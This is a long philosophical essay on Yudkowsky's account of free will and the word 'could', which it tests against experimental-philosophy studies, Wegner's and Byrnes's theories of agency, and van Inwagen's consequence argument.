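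So the engineer can truly say two things that sound contradictory: the robot could drop off the edge if it chose to, and it's physically impossible that it will. The first statement is about how the output controls the wheels, and the engineer can check it by sending the command DROP to the motors by hand and watching the robot go over. The second is about how the circumstances determine the output. Both can be true because they describe different parts of one causal chain.

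Yudkowsky's example in *Possibility and Could-ness* is NonSuicidalGuy, a man standing by a cliff. The man could jump, because jumping is one of the actions available to him, but it is impossible that he will hit the ground, because his brain will never choose to jump. Yudkowsky thinks it is safest to include the condition in the first statement and say "I could step off that cliff, if I wanted". He grants that the two statements sound odd together, and says it's no wonder people get confused.

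"Could, if it chose to" isn't true of everything. If the engineer clamps the robot's wheels, the robot can't drop even if it chooses to, because the command DROP no longer moves anything. Determinism alone doesn't have this effect, since the robot was already deterministic before the clamping, when its motors obeyed either command.

The example also shows what is wrong with translating determinism as "all actions except one are impossible". Suppose the engineer adds that sentence to the program's data. The sentence is true in that only one output will occur, but it is useless at line 2 because it doesn't identify which one. If the program responded by striking out an action at random, half the time it would rule out RAMP and break its axle. The label for what is ruled out is meant for results that no available action leads to, such as a covering of the first domino board. It doesn't apply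 to DROP, which is an available action with a known result.

This supplies the two operations missing from the stack trace of the woman deciding whether to take a job. Both options seem open to her because her planner marks both as reachable. A fixed future seems to take the decision away from her because she counts every option but one as ruled out, although only her own deliberation will establish which one remains.

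A determined outcome can still depend on deliberation. If the robot skipped lines 3 to 5, it would have no reason to return RAMP. Some people conclude that they needn't deliberate if the outcome is determined, but one of Yudkowsky's commenters compared this to thinking that it doesn't matter which program you run, because there will be some output either way.

Yudkowsky says that a decision algorithm can't work by directly outputting the only action it can output. Taken literally, this is too strong, because it holds for systems that choose by comparing consequences but not for reflexes and fixed rules. A programmer could replace the whole program with a single line that returns RAMP, and on this dock nobody would see any difference. But the shorter program would still take the ramp after the engineer put down the mat, because it doesn't compare results. The distinction fits ordinary experience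 fairly well, since few people feel they are choosing when they blink.

A commenter using the name of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised another difficulty with Yudkowsky's account, which is that people may never consider most of the things they could do. A wedding guest could have stood on his head even if the thought never occurred to him. The rule that basic actions are reachable from the start covers this case only if the label "reachable" applies to every action available to a person, including those the search never examines. "Could" then describes the space a mind searches, roughly as the commenter recommended, and is somewhat less a record of the steps the mind has taken.

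Another commenter thought the conditional was empty. Someone who didn't know celestial mechanics might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, and after learning better might insist that Mars could still be anywhere *if it wanted to*. This would only mean that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. But Mars moves without computing what would happen at other positions, whereas the robot takes the ramp partly because its program computed what would happen if it dropped.

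### Two senses of "could"

Yudkowsky warns that "could" has a second, closely related meaning. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that there is at least a small probability of a heart attack. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" would mean that having one is among the speaker's available actions, which is false for nearly everyone. Conversely, NonSuicidalGuy could jump off the cliff any time he wanted to, but somebody who knew him well enough would give no probability to his jumping.

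The two senses are easy to confuse because both usually apply while a person is deciding. Nobody evaluates an action they have already ruled out, so each option still under consideration is both reachable and somewhat probable. In the loading dock example, the two senses stop applying together at line 6. Once the program has returned RAMP, the probability of DROP is zero, but the robot still could have dropped, in the sense that its wheels would have carried out the command. For an engineer who did the calculation in advance, DROP was only ever possible in the reachability sense.

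Confusing these senses makes determinism seem false to people who are making a choice. They don't know what they will do, and Yudkowsky thinks they couldn't decide without first being uncertain. If they treat that uncertainty as a fact about the world, they conclude that the future itself is unsettled at that point, which is the mind projection fallacy again. He replies that "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory". He adds that if physics did become random wherever a person was undecided, the person would have less control over the result.

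### A chooser behind the desires

The robot's program contains sensor readings, rules about consequences and a ranking, but no separate component that chooses. Many people feel that they are different from the robot. In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky describes someone standing outside a burning orphanage until the thought of a burning child overcomes the fear of fire. He notes that some philosophers would say this is not enough for free will, because the rescuer must be the *ultimate* source of the decision, with nothing earlier fully determining it. On this view, if the rescuer went in because their parents taught them to help others, perhaps the parents made the decision.

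Yudkowsky replies that with a different upbringing, a different person would be standing there. If a different upbringing had somehow produced exactly the same brain, the same rescue would have followed, so the parents affect the decision only through the brain that makes it. His main reply is that events don't have a single true cause. An asteroid could have prevented the assassination of John F. Kennedy by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald, so even the absence of an asteroid is part of the murder's causal history. Similarly, the rescuer's decision, upbringing and evolutionary past can all have caused the rescue.

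He then explains why an extra chooser seems to exist. Someone who spends thirty minutes on a hard moral dilemma, going through the considerations one at a time, will find that none of them forces a decision on its own. The person may conclude that they don't force it together either, and that something else must have settled the matter. The rescuer might reason similarly afterwards: "I would have left the orphanage to burn if I'd had to stop a nuclear war next door, so my empathy doesn't compel me. I must have *allowed* it to." Yudkowsky replies that the wish to prevent a war would have outweighed the empathy, and that this wish is part of the rescuer too. Likewise, on the loading dock, neither the ranking nor the rules about damage produce RAMP alone, but explaining the output doesn't require a seventh line.

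Reflection strengthens the impression. When people focus on one desire, they notice that they could act against it, because acting against it is marked as reachable like any other action. The self that notices this seems separate from the desire, and because this happens with each desire, the self seems to stand above all of them. Yudkowsky thinks this is the same confusion as treating a hand as something separate from its fingers, and that a person's will consists of the desires, the way they combine, and the part that does the reflecting.

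Yudkowsky also argues that to be the ultimate source, you would have to write your whole life without it having influenced you first. Deciding your own actions, personality and childhood, as a novelist does for a character, wouldn't be enough, because you would decide according to preferences you already had. He imagines a woman, Jane, who travels back in time, builds herself out of atoms and directs her own childhood. She still wouldn't qualify, because the Jane who set out was already a product of that childhood. He argues that if even Jane can't be an ultimate source, the ordinary feeling of choosing freely can't be reliable evidence that the person who has it is one. It would be better to find out when the feeling occurs and use that to work out what it indicates.

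Yudkowsky discusses blame in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*. He supposes that an alien created Lenin, knowing that Lenin would enslave millions, and says that Lenin would still be a jerk. Compatibilists tend to distinguish people whom somebody has manipulated from people whose choices merely have causes. As a commenter pointed out, the philosophers who see no relevant difference are usually incompatibilists, and they use the comparison to question whether anyone is responsible under determinism. Yudkowsky accepts the comparison but concludes that people can be responsible in both cases.

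Another commenter made the case harder by imagining that the alien alters an existing person's brain just enough to produce a bad act later. The commenter suggested that the alteration created a new person, who is to blame, in line with Yudkowsky's claim that another upbringing would have produced somebody else. The commenter admitted that this was a bit of a stretch, and it seems to be one, because people change a good deal during their lives and others still treat them as the same person.

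### Why Yudkowsky rejects the word "illusion"

Yudkowsky wrote under *Possibility and Could-ness*, "I am not saying that choice is an illusion," in reply to some readers who assumed he had shown that it was. He wrote that choosing doesn't require that it was physically possible to choose differently. Saying "I could have chosen differently" doesn't require it either, because that uses a different sense of "could". He compared a choice to a calculator adding numbers. The calculator's answer is completely determined, and it is still really adding. In the same way, somebody who weighs considerations that then determine what they do has really deliberated and really chosen.

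He also wrote that "determined is not the same as predetermined". A result is predetermined if something other than the deliberation has fixed it and the deliberation makes no difference, as in the story of the Determinator. A choice is determined if the deliberation itself produces it in a lawful way.

One reader compared people to a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is in fact on autoplay. Yudkowsky replied that he had no idea what state of the world the phrase "deliberation is illusory" was supposed to describe. Years later, another commenter explained what is wrong with the comparison. The child's illusion is that he controls the character on the screen, when nothing he does affects it. What a person's brain does, by contrast, almost always causes what the body does.

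In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky thinks the feeling of freedom occurs when he believes he can carry out each of several actions without interference, doesn't yet know which one he will take, and is judging their consequences by his emotions and morals. These conditions sometimes fail, for instance when he is in jail or when a decision is so forced that he never feels any uncertainty. The rest of the time the feeling is accurate. He is therefore willing to say he has free will "appropriately defined", though he usually avoids the phrase because it means too many things to too many people. LessWrong's wiki went further and called the question "fully and completely dissolved", while some of his readers thought he had only restated classical compatibilism.

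His refusal to speak of an illusion depends on the assumption that the deliberation people are aware of is, at least mostly, the process that determines what they do. Michael Vassar, another commenter, doubted this for deliberation in words. He thought that people make up much of it after the fact, and that neural algorithms nobody hears carry out the deliberation that determines actions. If he is right, the planner may still be there and may still mark actions as reachable, but somebody who listens to their own reasons for a choice could sometimes be in the position of the child with the video game. Psychologists can investigate how often that happens, but Yudkowsky's posts cite no experiments on it.

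## Do intuitions about free will arise in the way the dissolution says?

Yudkowsky's solution is a claim about what happens in people's minds, so experiments could show that it is wrong. He traces the worry about determinism to a mental diagram in which "Me" and "Physics" compete to produce the future. If he is right, people who think determinism rules out free will should tend to imagine that determinism makes their own thinking irrelevant. He also says that "could" expresses a planner's label for reachable states. If this is correct, people's answers about what somebody could do should match the actions that a planner in that person's place would mark as available.

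Since the mid-2000s, philosophers have run many surveys and experiments on what ordinary people think about free will. They mostly wanted to know whether people are natural compatibilists or incompatibilists, and they weren't testing Yudkowsky's account, but their results bear on both predictions.

### A bank robbery and a murder

In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), Nahmias, Morris and colleagues challenged the common claim that determinism strikes most people as a threat to free will. In one of their stories, a future supercomputer uses all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world to deduce, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at a specific time in 2195, and he does. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues report in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* that 76% of participants said Jeremy robbed the bank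 of his own free will, and 83% said he was morally responsible. The answers were similar in versions where he saved a child from a fire or went jogging.

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) got the opposite result by asking a more abstract question. They told undergraduates at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, whatever happened before completely causes everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries, his decision had to happen. Universe B is the same except that the past doesn't completely cause human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought that Universe B was more like ours. Nichols and Knobe then asked some of them whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. They told others about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside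 to be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said that Bill was fully responsible.

The story about Bill was longer than the abstract question and might have made the students forget which universe he lived in, so Nichols and Knobe cut the description of the murder to a single sentence. Half of the students still said that he could be fully responsible. In another experiment, every question was about a particular man. Most students said that somebody who cheats on his taxes in Universe A can't be fully responsible, while a clear majority said that a serial rapist there can be. Nichols and Knobe concluded that people have an incompatibilist theory, and that strong emotions probably stop them from applying it properly. They also took seriously the idea that people normally judge responsibility through emotional reactions. In that case, asking people for a theory of responsibility may be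 as misleading as asking them about the principles of syntax to find out how they speak.

The split also appears outside Utah. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, point out that when other researchers put the abstract question to people in several cultures, between a quarter and a third in each gave the minority answer. In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues published a survey of 5,268 people in twenty countries, who tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he couldn't have done otherwise or wasn't the ultimate source of his act. Being the source mattered more to American, European and Middle Eastern participants than to Asian ones. Across cultures, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider free will incompatible with determinism. This counts somewhat against the view that incompatibilism is a simple confusion,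 because one would expect reflective people to be less prone to such a confusion.

Yudkowsky is trying to explain why the question is puzzling, so he doesn't need either side to have the majority. He would expect people to have both intuitions, and Joshua Knobe now thinks that they do. In comments under his essay *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Knobe suggests that ordinary people feel the same conflict that philosophers feel but aren't puzzled enough to spend decades on it. This supports the general idea that two mental processes disagree, but it doesn't show that they are the ones Yudkowsky describes.

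### Does determinism seem to make thinking irrelevant?

The best evidence for the first prediction comes from Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*. They suspected that many apparent incompatibilists misread the story about a deterministic universe, thinking that a person in it would do the same thing regardless of what they thought, wanted or tried to do. Murray and Nahmias call this bypassing, because the causes of the action go around the person's mind. Determinism doesn't imply bypassing. Yudkowsky similarly holds that a determined choice need not be predetermined.

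Participants read about either Universe A or a universe that someone keeps re-creating from the same starting conditions, with the same results each time. They then rated statements about free will and responsibility, and others about bypassing, such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". Participants who agreed more with the bypassing statements tended to attribute less free will and responsibility, with a correlation of about −0.73. Murray and Nahmias concluded that most people give incompatibilist answers only when they make the bypassing mistake, and that the vast majority of those who understand determinism think it is compatible with free will.

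If that is right, Yudkowsky's diagnosis was good. But in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols argue that Murray and Nahmias reverse cause and effect. They think people first judge that nobody in Universe A has free will, and then conclude that people's thoughts there have no effect.

Murray and Nahmias had relied on mediation analysis, a statistical method. They found that the description a participant read predicted the answers about free will, but not once the analysis accounted for the answers about bypassing. One would expect this if the description affected judgements about free will only by making people think of bypassing. But the method assumes the direction of causation. As Rose and Nichols point out, wet roads predict rain just as rain predicts wet roads. When Murray and Nahmias reran their analysis with the two sets of answers swapped, it supported that causal order too.

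Rose and Nichols therefore collected new answers from 60 people and compared how well each causal order fitted them. The answers differed significantly from what the model that put bypassing first predicted (p = 0.001), but not from what the model that put free will first predicted (p = 0.34). This evidence is only moderately strong, because the sample was small and Rose and Nichols acknowledge that they couldn't rule out causes that neither model included. For example, participants may have answered both sets of questions from a vague sense that nothing in Universe A is up to anybody.

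Changing what people believe about bypassing is a more direct test than comparing models. Murray and Nahmias tried this by adding to the story that bypassing does not occur, and participants then attributed more free will and responsibility. Yet for Universe A, the share who thought bypassing occurs fell only from 66% to 49%, even though the story explicitly denied it. Nahmias and Thompson blame the wording, since the story calls human decision-making the "one exception" in Universe B, which may suggest that nobody in Universe A really makes decisions. Rose and Nichols think the participants meant what they said.

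A further experiment by Rose and Nichols, with 95 people, makes their interpretation more plausible. Participants read about a deterministic universe in which John orders French fries, John adds 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocks over a tree. They rated their agreement with a statement that the obvious cause had no effect, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and said whether such events happen in that universe at all.

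| Event in the deterministic universe | Average agreement that its obvious cause has no effect | Share saying such events happen there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| people make decisions | 4.75 | 53% |
| people add numbers | 3.50 | 88% |
| trees fall over | 2.00 | 100% |

Most of these participants would have accepted Yudkowsky's comparison with a calculator for adding, but nearly half rejected it for choosing. Those who said nobody there makes decisions were also more likely to say that thoughts and wants have no effect.

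This result doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he has two explanations of the worry and the result conflicts only with the first. The first is the rivalry between "Me" and "Physics", which predicts that people start by thinking that deciding makes no difference (bypassing) and lose their belief in free will as a result. The second is the conflict between a planner's labels. Somebody who takes determinism to rule out every action but one may well think that there is nothing to decide, and only then that deciding makes no difference, which is the order Rose and Nichols found. If Rose and Nichols are right, the conflict between labels is the better explanation, and people arrive at the diagram with two arrows later.

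Bypassing judgements are also strangely selective. Knobe reports that people say a computer's output in a deterministic universe would depend on its data and code, but that a person's actions there would not depend on the person's beliefs and values. They also think that somebody there could crave ice cream and give in, but couldn't crave it and resist. The "Me" and "Physics" diagram can explain why people treat computers differently, since few people think a computer has a self that competes with its circuits. The ice cream judgement is harder for Yudkowsky to explain. Walking past the shop and walking into it are both actions a planner could choose, so determinism should threaten both equally. He could perhaps appeal to his account of the self that seems to stand above every desire, since people may think this self does the resisting.

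### Jill's vote

Nahmias and Thompson tested how people respond to a story that doesn't leave out the person's reasons. Their participants read about Jill, who wears a lightweight brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict with 100% accuracy everything she will decide, before she is aware of deciding. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Green for governor, and she does.

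Of the 122 students whose answers Nahmias and Thompson analysed, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Green of her own free will, and 88% agreed that she made choices during the experiment. Only 21% thought that her reasons had no effect, and those students were more likely to deny free will. In another version, the neuroscientists could secretly alter Jill's brain to change her decisions. When they did so, 80% of participants said that she lacked free will, and 59% said that her reasons played no role. Yudkowsky would predict roughly this pattern, in which people accept that free decisions can be caused by brain activity but deny free will when the cause bypasses the person's reasons.

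It also fits what he wrote about press releases in which the brain, rather than the person, makes a choice. Nahmias and Thompson describe an earlier experiment that used stories in which every action was determined, either by thoughts, desires and plans or by chemical reactions and neural processes. People were more willing to attribute free will when the story described the causes in psychological terms.

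The weakness of these studies is that nobody can be sure which universe the participants had in mind. As Nadelhoffer and colleagues put it, participants may not "track" the determinism in a story. They may notice that the story is deterministic without seeing what follows from this, or see what follows but forget it when they answer. Since most people believe that human decisions aren't determined, participants may put some chance back into the story without realising it.

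Nadelhoffer and colleagues tested this with 1,296 people in the United States, using the supercomputer story and the story about a universe that someone keeps re-creating. The twelve versions varied, among other things, in whether the act was good or bad and whether a person or a robot did it. Nearly everyone could repeat that the supercomputer deduces exactly what will happen. Participants also rated statements such as "There was at least a slight chance that Jeremy would not rob the bank", which is false in the story. The study found that people who judged Jeremy free and responsible had commonly assumed some indeterminism. Many apparent compatibilists may therefore have been judging a man in a universe with chance in it. An earlier study had found the same problem with stories about predicting decisions from brain activity, so the problem may affect the results about Jill too.

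This fits Yudkowsky's view that people mistake their own uncertainty for an unsettled future. But some of the statements participants rated are not good evidence for that view. One was that Jeremy "has the ability to change his mind". Somebody who fully accepted determinism and Yudkowsky's account of "could" would agree, because Jeremy would change his mind if he judged the robbery a bad idea. The same person would reject the statement about a slight chance. A test of Yudkowsky's account would have to analyze the two kinds of statement separately.

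Some participants seem to accept contradictory statements. Replying to Knobe in 2025, Sam Murray described a study he had done with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis. A fair number of participants agreed that a person in a story would act a certain way no matter what, and also that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. Murray concluded that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism, so there is no ordinary view of it to discover. Knobe replied that people might have the concept and still be torn. A planner with conflicting labels would give answers like these, but so would a person who didn't understand the question.

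### What people think someone could do

There is less evidence on the second prediction. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment in which Nichols asked children and adults about events such as a pot of water boiling and a girl stealing a candy bar. He asked whether each event had to happen if everything in the world was the same right up until it occurred. Both groups were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to steal. We would expect this if people mark the girl's other actions as available to her, since a pot has no actions to mark, but we would also expect it if people simply believe that human choices aren't determined.

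Murray and Nahmias found some support for Yudkowsky's view that "I could have done otherwise" can be true in a deterministic world. They report that most people's concepts of choice and of the ability to do otherwise don't commit them to incompatibilism.

Experiments on judgments of possibility in general fit Yudkowsky's planner less well. In 2017 the psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman found that people more often called immoral and irrational actions impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. The planner marks all its basic actions as reachable before it judges any of them, so it should immediately mark stealing a car as reachable for a stranded traveller. Phillips and Cushman's results suggest that people instead start with a shorter list that already leaves out options not worth considering. A planner would save time by working from such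 a list, but people's quick sense of what they could do would then depend on their values as well as their abilities, which is not how Yudkowsky describes the "reachable" label.

Children's answers raise a similar difficulty. Tamar Kushnir and colleagues found in 2015 that between the ages of four and six, children become more likely to say that a person can choose to act against a strong desire. Leaving a cookie on the plate is a simple action, so a four-year-old's planner should already mark it as available. Perhaps younger children think a strong desire settles what a person will do, and only later learn that people can resist one.

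### Wegner on the feeling of having done something

In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory, people feel that they have willed an action when they interpret one of their thoughts as its cause. They do so when the thought comes just before the action and fits it, and they notice no other cause. This explanation of the experience of will does not mention planning. Suppose that whenever a certain branch was about to move in the wind, you happened to look at it and think of it moving in just that way. You would soon feel that you were moving the branch. If you saw a squirrel jump onto it, the feeling would go away.

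Wegner collected cases in which people do something without feeling that they are doing it, or feel that they have done something they haven't. At Victorian séances, people rested their hands on a table and were sure that spirits were moving it, until Michael Faraday measured the forces and found that the sitters were pushing. People with alien hand syndrome see one of their hands undo buttons or move checkers without feeling that they are doing it. People who press a lift button that isn't connected to anything may feel that they have called the lift. Wegner compared conscious will to a ship's compass, which shows where the ship is heading but doesn't steer it. He concluded that the feeling of acting is an inference the mind makes about itself, and that unconscious processes produce both the action and the thought that seems to cause it.

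These cases show that the feeling can be wrong, but not that it usually is. Wegner acknowledged that it often matches a real connection between thought and action. He still called conscious will an illusion, a word Yudkowsky refuses to use for choice.

The two accounts can mostly both be true, because they explain different feelings. Wegner explains why people feel they did something, and Yudkowsky explains why several options seemed open to them beforehand. The accounts conflict if the conscious weighing of options is only a preview of a decision that other processes are making. Yudkowsky's planner might still exist in that case, but people would be wrong to think they were watching it work.

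### Why other people seem free too

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected in 2008 that some explanations of this kind lead to a false conclusion. If people felt free only because they can't model their own choices before making them, they would have no reason to think that anybody else was free. Yet people attribute free will to others all the time, and nearly everyone who judged Jeremy, Bill or Jill was judging a stranger.

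The objection defeats any account that relies only on the limits of self-prediction. Yudkowsky's account also uses the label "reachable", and people can work out which actions are available to somebody else, as when they say that a man on a cliff could jump. This requires an extra step in which people use their own planner on the other person's behalf.

In *The Active Self* (2024), Steven Byrnes needs no such step, because he starts with other people. Byrnes is an AI alignment researcher with a close interest in neuroscience, and the essay is part of a series on how people intuitively model their own minds. He thinks the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. It soon learns to predict a rock, and it learns to ignore the individual specks of static on a television, which it never predicts. But a live mouse keeps attracting attention and doing unexpected things. Byrnes proposes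 that the brain deals with this by treating surprisingness as a property of the mouse, much as people treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls this imagined property "vitalistic force" and thinks it is another case of the mind projection fallacy.

People and animals are also predictable in one respect. You can't foresee exactly how a man will reach for his coffee, but you can be fairly sure he will end up drinking it. Byrnes thinks children learn to describe this pattern as wanting, and then notice the same pattern in their own minds. A thought of something attractive comes up, ideas for getting it follow in an order the child can't foresee, and often the child ends up with the thing. So the child's brain assumes that something inside has vitalistic force and does the wanting, which Byrnes calls the Active Self. He thinks nothing in the brain corresponds to it, although the planning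 it is supposed to explain is real.

This gives Byrnes a different explanation of the worry about determinism. If being unpredictable is part of what the Active Self is, then nobody can imagine it with a deterministic mechanism underneath, any more than they can imagine a square circle. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that determinism works through a person's deliberation rather than bypassing it, and he used to give much the same answer to questions about free will. He now thinks this answer doesn't explain why people resist it. He also suspects that the same intuition lies behind the argument that AI is "just math" and so could never do what human scientists do.

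Some of Byrnes's readers didn't recognise themselves in his description. He had originally called the Active Self the "homunculus", and one reader was astonished that anyone could think of themselves that way. He changed the term in January 2026, saying that he had underestimated how much people's ideas of themselves vary. Another reader looked for a homunculus between ranking the options and acting on the best one, and in most everyday situations found nothing. That reader's description of making a choice closely resembles Yudkowsky's planner.

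### Telling the accounts apart

The existing experiments give Byrnes mixed support. His account explains why people exempt computers from bypassing, since few people see vitalistic force in a computer. It also explains the ice cream case better than Yudkowsky's does. Byrnes thinks people treat an unwelcome urge as something that happens to the Active Self and resisting it as something the Active Self does. On this view, a universe without Active Selves would still have cravings but no resistance to them.

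The answers about Jill count against Byrnes. About two thirds of the participants agreed that the scanner would show that particular brain states cause each decision, and they were no more likely than the rest to deny that people have free will. Nahmias and Thompson also cite a representative survey of 330 people in the United States, in which 74% agreed that people could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws governing human behaviour. If Byrnes is right, these people should have found the idea almost unthinkable. He could reply that they agreed with the sentence without really imagining the mechanism. This reply is hard to dismiss, given the evidence that people add chance back into deterministic stories.

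One could compare the accounts more directly by showing people two programs, one that displays which actions it is considering and why it rejects all but one, and another that hides its planning but behaves in a lively, surprising way. If the sense that something could have acted otherwise comes from seeing the available options, people should have it more strongly about the first program, whereas Byrnes would expect them to have it about the second. Surprise alone wouldn't be enough. Byrnes notes that a Geiger counter is unpredictable but still seems like a mere mechanism, while Homer Simpson seems alive even in a rerun.

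An experimenter could test Wegner's account by leaving people's options and deliberation alone and interfering only with the moment of action, for instance by making it look as if something else had moved their hand. Wegner would expect them to lose the feeling that they had acted. If Yudkowsky is also right, they should still say they could have done something else.

People who lack an Active Self would be the most informative participants. Byrnes believes some experienced meditators no longer have the concept, and they evidently still plan, since they cook dinner and catch trains. If determinism doesn't trouble them, the worry probably comes from the Active Self and not from a planner's labels alone. But if they still feel that determinism takes their options away, Yudkowsky's explanation would look better than Byrnes's. An experimenter would need people whose experience had changed but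 who hadn't also adopted a philosophy that denies the self, because such a philosophy might affect their answers whatever they felt.

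## Is the problem of free will gone once the intuitions are explained?

Even if further experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that people's sense of having options comes from a planner's labels, philosophers could still deny that he has solved the problem of free will. Some would say that compatibilists have held the same view for centuries, and others that he has explained why people believe they have options without showing whether they do.

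### An old analysis of "could"

Robin Z, a commenter who had taken a course on free will, told Yudkowsky under *Possibility and Could-ness* that his position was almost exactly what philosophers call classical compatibilism. Classical compatibilists hold that "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to". Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, traces this approach from David Hume to twentieth-century philosophers such as G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer. Yudkowsky's "I could step off that cliff, if I wanted" has the same form. Such statements can be true even if determinism is true, because they are about what would follow from a choice and leave open whether the person was able to make it.

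Critics such as Keith Lehrer attacked that gap. In the 1960s Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red candies when he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since he is physically able to. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so it seems false that he could take one. It doesn't help to add that he would have chosen to take one if he had chosen to make that choice, because that starts the regress Locke complained about.

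Yudkowsky's man by the cliff is in much the same position, since his brain will never choose to jump, yet Yudkowsky says that he could jump. Saying "he could" sounds right for the man by the cliff but wrong for the man with the candies, so the account needs a way to distinguish them.

The loading dock robot suggests a way to distinguish Lehrer's man from the man by the cliff. The robot drops when there is a foam mat below the dock, because its program compares results. Suppose a faulty line in the program rules out DROP whatever the sensors detect. The wheels would still respond to the command DROP, so the robot would still drop if it chose to, but no mat, however thick, would make the program issue the command. Lehrer's man is like the faulty robot if he would refuse the candy even to save his life. The man by the cliff is like the working robot if he would jump into deep water to rescue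 a child. If nothing would make him jump, he has a phobia too, and one might hesitate to say that he could jump.

After the course, Robin Z moved to a similar view, that people choose freely if they use a reasonable enough process and other reasonable processes could have supported a different choice. Yudkowsky describes a planner that has the parts needed for this distinction, but he doesn't draw it.

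Robin Z was therefore largely right about the theory of freedom, and the counterexamples to that theory also apply to Yudkowsky's account. But classical compatibilists mostly offered a translation of "could", and their opponents replied that they themselves meant something more by the word. Yudkowsky tries to explain where the idea of something more comes from. In the comments on *The Ultimate Source*, he complained that most of the philosophical literature on free will "fails to drive at either psychology or reduction".

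### An argument that mentions no feelings

Yudkowsky's example of the socks illustrates that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't by itself show whether it is true. An incompatibilist can therefore accept everything he says about planners and still offer an argument that doesn't depend on how choosing feels. The best-known such argument is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which *No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) sets out step by step.

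Let P describe the whole world at some moment before there were any people, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be the statement that a certain woman takes a job. "Nobody has a choice about p" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The argument uses two rules. Under Rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Under Rule Beta, if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about the statement "if p, then q", then nobody has a choice about q. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether it rains, and nobody has a choice about whether the road gets wet if it rains, then nobody has a choice about whether the road gets wet.

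| Step | Claim | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Necessarily, if P and L are both true, Q is true | determinism |
| 2 | Necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true | step 1, by logic |
| 3 | Nobody has a choice about whether, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true | step 2, Rule Alpha |
| 4 | Nobody has a choice about P | nobody can affect the distant past |
| 5 | Nobody has a choice about whether, if L is true, Q is true | steps 3 and 4, Rule Beta |
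| 6 | Nobody has a choice about L | nobody can affect the laws of nature |
| 7 | Nobody has a choice about Q | steps 5 and 6, Rule Beta |

Yudkowsky's explanation of the feeling of freedom removes none of these steps, because none of them refers to a feeling. His account of "could" may do better, because it suggests what it means to have a choice. Suppose nobody has a choice about a fact if it would still hold no matter which available action anyone took. Both rules then look sound, but step 7 is false, because if the woman turned the job down, she wouldn't take it. Step 1 only states determinism, so the mistake has to be in step 4 or step 6. This means that if she had turned the job down, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have been different.

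Some compatibilists accept this about the past and others accept it about the laws. Neither group thinks that anyone can change the past or break a law. Yudkowsky doesn't say which he accepts, but his causal diagrams suggest the laws, because he asks what would follow if the present changed and the past stayed the same. In a deterministic world, that would require a breach of the laws somewhere. Cyr and Gilley note that many philosophers consider either concession too much to accept.

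The best reply is that steps 4 and 6 seem obvious only because nobody can *cause* the past or the laws to be different. If "has a choice about" means "can cause to be otherwise" throughout the argument, steps 4 and 6 are true, but Rule Beta fails. If the woman turned the job down, she would cause it to be false that she takes it, but she wouldn't cause any change in the past or the laws. The rule works for the rain because the rain doesn't reach the road through anyone's decision, whereas the past leads to her taking the job only through her decision. David Lewis defended compatibilism with a similar distinction. Perhaps a planner uses something like Rule Beta to discard hopeless plans, which would explain why the rule seems so natural.

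This is a good reply, but it is an argument that free will is compatible with determinism, and Yudkowsky told his readers not to produce one. His explanation of the intuitions may make the reply easier to accept, but can't replace it.

The explanation may do little for someone who feels the force of the argument, as an exchange under *The Ultimate Source* shows. Kip Werking, who had drafted a paper on biases that favour belief in free will, wrote that he had been disturbed by the thought that circumstances outside his control had fixed his whole life before he was born. Yudkowsky answered that a life is determined by the past but "was not written before you were born". Werking pointed out that he had said "fixed", not "written". They agreed about determinism, and mostly about how people make decisions, but disagreed about whether that left anything to worry about.

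### Alternatives at the level of the agent

The philosopher Christian List thinks he can reject the consequence argument without denying that the past and the laws of nature are fixed. He argues that it confuses two levels of description, because determinism is about what is physically possible and free will is about what is possible for an agent. Psychology describes agents in much less detail than physics describes atoms.

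Suppose that on Friday the woman is undecided about the job, and that two slightly different arrangements of her atoms, X and Y, would both amount to that same state of mind. Under the laws of physics, X leads to her accepting on Saturday and Y leads to her declining. Each physical arrangement has only one future, but the same psychological state can lead to either decision. List thinks these alternatives are real, because the best theories of human behaviour, such as decision theory, explain what people do as choices among several options, and he thinks we should believe in whatever our best theories require.

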